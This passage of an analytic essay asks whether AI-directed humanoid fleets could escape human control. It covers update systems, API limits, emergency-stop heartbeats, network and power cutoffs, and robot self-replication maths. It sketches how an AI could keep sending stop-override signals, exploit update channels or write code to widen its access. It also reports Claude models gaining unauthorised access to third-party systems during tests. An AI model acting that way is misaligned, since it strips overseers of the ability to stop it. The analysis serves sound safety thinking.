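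Whoever updates the software has more power over a fleet than the people who work beside it. Some of the AI in Spot's inspection software already changes without any action by the customer, and Boston Dynamics advertises that model improvements "automatically happen behind the scenes". A faulty or malicious update could therefore reach every site at once. An AI that wanted to control many robots would not have to break into each one if it could get into the system that sends out updates. The maker could also use that system to stop the whole fleet, as long as it still controlled the system.

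A narrow API is another form of control. In the living-room demonstration, the Gemini model could use only the functions the engineers had given it. That limit holds only while the model has no other access to the robot. Opus 4.7 wrote its own control programs for the Go2, and a model that can write and run code on the robot's computer may be able to give itself more functions.

Someone could also prompt the directing model into a dangerous action. DeepMind has published 1,500 prompts that test for this. UA.News reports that a system using Gemini 4 Argon responded safely 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent for ER 2. If both rates apply to the full set, 18 prompts drew unsafe responses from the newer system and about 400 from the older one. A person who could try thousands of prompts would probably find one that works on either system.

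There are several ways to switch off a robot, and each depends on something different.

- **By hand.** In Project Fetch, one team told its robot to walk at 1 m/s for five seconds although the other team's table stood less than 5 m away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. One person can do that with a small quadruped, but would be unwise to try it with a moving 90 kg humanoid.
- **By missed signals.** Software that controls Spot through the API normally has to keep an emergency-stop program in contact with the robot. If the contact ceases, Spot lowers itself to the ground and cuts power to its motors. This protects people only if they run the emergency-stop program themselves, because an AI in charge of the control software could keep sending the signal.
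- **By cutting the network.** Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so a robot that relies on it loses its direction when the connection ends. Google also offers a smaller model that runs on the robot itself and needs no connection.
- **By cutting the electricity.** Atlas has two to four hours of battery life. With one charged spare for every battery in use, a fleet could work for eight hours at most after the charging stations went dead.

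Tesla and Boston Dynamics have said little publicly about how they would stop a whole fleet of humanoids remotely. To stop safely, each robot would first have to sit or lie down, which requires its balance software to carry out the command. Cutting the electricity supply is the most dependable way to stop the robots, because the supply is outside the robot and no software on the robot can restore it.

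### A thousand Atlas robots and no people

Suppose software directs 1,000 Atlas robots in a car plant, and then all the people leave. The electricity and the network stay on, and nobody outside tries to interfere.

If the robots had only today's skills, car production would stop within minutes, because people do most of the final assembly in a car plant. Boston Dynamics does not expect Atlas to start assembling parts until around 2030. The robots could keep putting parts in order until the delivery racks were full. The experiment is more interesting if we assume they can do every job on the line.

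They would run out of parts on the first day, because car plants save space by holding very little stock, often only a few hours' worth of bulky items such as seats. No lorries would bring more, since the people who drive them have gone and Atlas cannot drive one. Some of the plant's fixed robots would also halt in an emergency stop, which the safety standard requires a person to reset. An Atlas could perhaps press the button, but this would defeat the purpose of the rule.

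Suppose that parts keep arriving anyway. Robots would then drop out because of failures that nobody clears and joints that nobody replaces. If each robot does 1,200 tasks in a 20-hour day, and one broken joint among its 56 is enough to stop it, then

robots still working = 1,000 × e^−(tasks × stoppage rate + hours × 56 ÷ joint life)

where the stoppage rate is the share of tasks that end in a failure the robots cannot clear themselves. The joint lives below are invented, since neither company has published any. A stoppage rate of one in 1,000 corresponds to Playter's standard for a useful robot, if people have to clear every failure.

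| Stoppage rate | Average joint life | After a day | After a week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 hours | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 hours | 790 | 200 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 hours | 980 | 850 | 500 |

In the first case, the plant's robots would be standing idle or lying in the aisles by the middle of the week. The second case has a tenth as many stoppages, but almost no robots would be moving after a month because joints would fail about as often as tasks did. In the third, joints also last ten times as long, and half the fleet would still be working after a month. A fleet's prospects could therefore change quickly if task reliability and joint life improved together, and an observer who followed only the AI would miss the improvement in the joints.

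Robots that could rescue each other would do much better. Three Atlas robots could carry a fallen one without exceeding their sustained load of 30 kg each. If they could also replace a joint, the stock of spare parts would limit how long they could keep working. At a joint life of 10,000 hours, a working fleet of 1,000 would use 112 joints a day. Spares for a tenth of the fleet's joints would last 50 days. After that, the robots would need new gears, motors and electronics from other factories, which would also have to run without people.

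The weakest of the four premises is that the robots can keep themselves in working order. Boston Dynamics has not shown one Atlas repairing another. People in Massachusetts machine its robots' parts, assemble them and do the repairs. Sözcü reports Musk's claim on 3 December that Tesla's parts are tough enough to work for a long time without engineers, but gives no figure in hours.

If the power company cut the plant's supply, the fleet would stop the same day, so the plant's owner would not have to wait a month for any of this.

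### An AI that uses people and computers instead

An AI may not need robots. It could pay or persuade people to do physical work, and it could do a lot through computers alone. A person can replace a failed power supply without training data, recover from most mistakes and look after their own health. At $30 an hour, the $16,900 that a Go2 costs would pay for about 560 hours of such help.

Both routes have precedents. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office, and people did the physical work. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the group behind Project Fetch, also lists four incidents, none involving a robot, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party computer systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that this had happened to three organisations during badly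 configured evaluations. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

The objection is right about the near future. An AI that set out to do harm in 2026 would do much more with a stolen password or a hired courier than with an Optimus, so what humanoid robots can do is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is today.

This argument is less convincing over the long run, because an AI that acts through people still depends on them. People can refuse, ask questions, or go to the police. They also keep the power stations and chip plants running, which gives even an AI with no interest in human welfare a reason to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative. Robots that could do all that work would remove this reason.

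Human cooperation is a weaker safeguard when the people involved don't know what they are helping with. A courier can deliver a box without knowing who ordered it or what it is for. Each person may do something harmless, and nobody may see enough of the plan to object. People are most likely to stop an AI if many of them learn what it is doing while it still needs their work.

### Robots that build robots

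Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the best-known case that robots matter most when they can build more robots. Its essay *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought thinks could multiply physical output about tenfold within a few years. This stage is close to the objection's picture of an AI that uses people. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, very small machines build things atom by atom.

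The second stage concerns humanoids. Forethought estimates that, with today's physical technology and AI to do all the thinking, robots and their factories could double in number about once a year. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become about 10 million in ten years. In the podcast discussion *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill consider doubling times as short as a week, which would produce the same growth in ten weeks.

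Whether a fleet grows at all depends on a simple ratio:

robots built per robot = working life in hours ÷ robot-hours needed to build one

If each robot does less work in its lifetime than it takes to build another, including every part and raw material, the fleet shrinks however well an AI directs it. Tesla's hoped-for production cost of $20,000 gives a rough idea of how much work that is, because most of what a company pays for a product ends up as someone's wages. At an average of $20 an hour, $20,000 would pay for at most 1,000 hours of work. A robot as productive as a person would then have to last up to 1,000 hours, or 50 days at 20 hours a day, to replace itself.

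In October, Musk could not yet assume that an Optimus robot would last through a month of use. A robot that lasted 600 hours would build six tenths of a successor, so each generation would be 40 percent smaller than the last. One that lasted 10,000 hours would build ten successors. Musk also claims that Optimus could be five times as productive as an average person. If that came from working faster and not just longer, a robot could build a successor in 200 hours, but nothing Tesla has shown supports this. The calculation also favors the robots by leaving out most of the machine tools, buildings and mines that they would have to duplicate.

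A commenter on the essay on the forum LessWrong points out that ordinary robots depend on complicated global supply chains. The commenter expects engineered organisms to multiply faster, since fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. The commenter accepts that something might multiply very fast, but doubts that it would be a machine like Atlas.

Musk told investors that Tesla's Optimus has more than 10,000 separate parts, almost all of them new, and that no supply chain for them existed, according to Yicai. Even if robots could make 99 percent of those parts, about 100 would still have to come from factories that people run, and one missing part can hold up a whole robot.

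Chips are probably the hardest of them. Tesla plans to get chips for its robots from Terafab, a plant in Texas where early construction has begun, according to MarketBeat. 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) gives the end of 2028 as the target for mass production. If a chip plant takes about two years to build, the number of robots cannot double every year for long unless someone builds the plants well in advance or much faster. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss limits from natural resources, which more robots would not remove.

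Defenders of the idea can answer that a chip plant takes two years because skilled workers are scarce and work in shifts, and that millions of robots could build many plants at the same time. Products also tend to become quicker and cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. But these answers depend on robots that can already do most skilled manual work, which current robots cannot do.

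The argument therefore gives a sound account of what would happen if the ratio rose well above one, but it is weak evidence about when that would happen. Today people do most of the work in building these robots. Boston Dynamics is looking into using robot arms for part of Atlas's assembly, and Tesla's workers still put together much of the Optimus hand manually. The most informative number either company could publish on this question is the hours of human work that go into each finished robot, including its parts. If that number halved every year and the robots also lasted longer, Forethought's second stage would be worth taking seriously as a near-term possibility.
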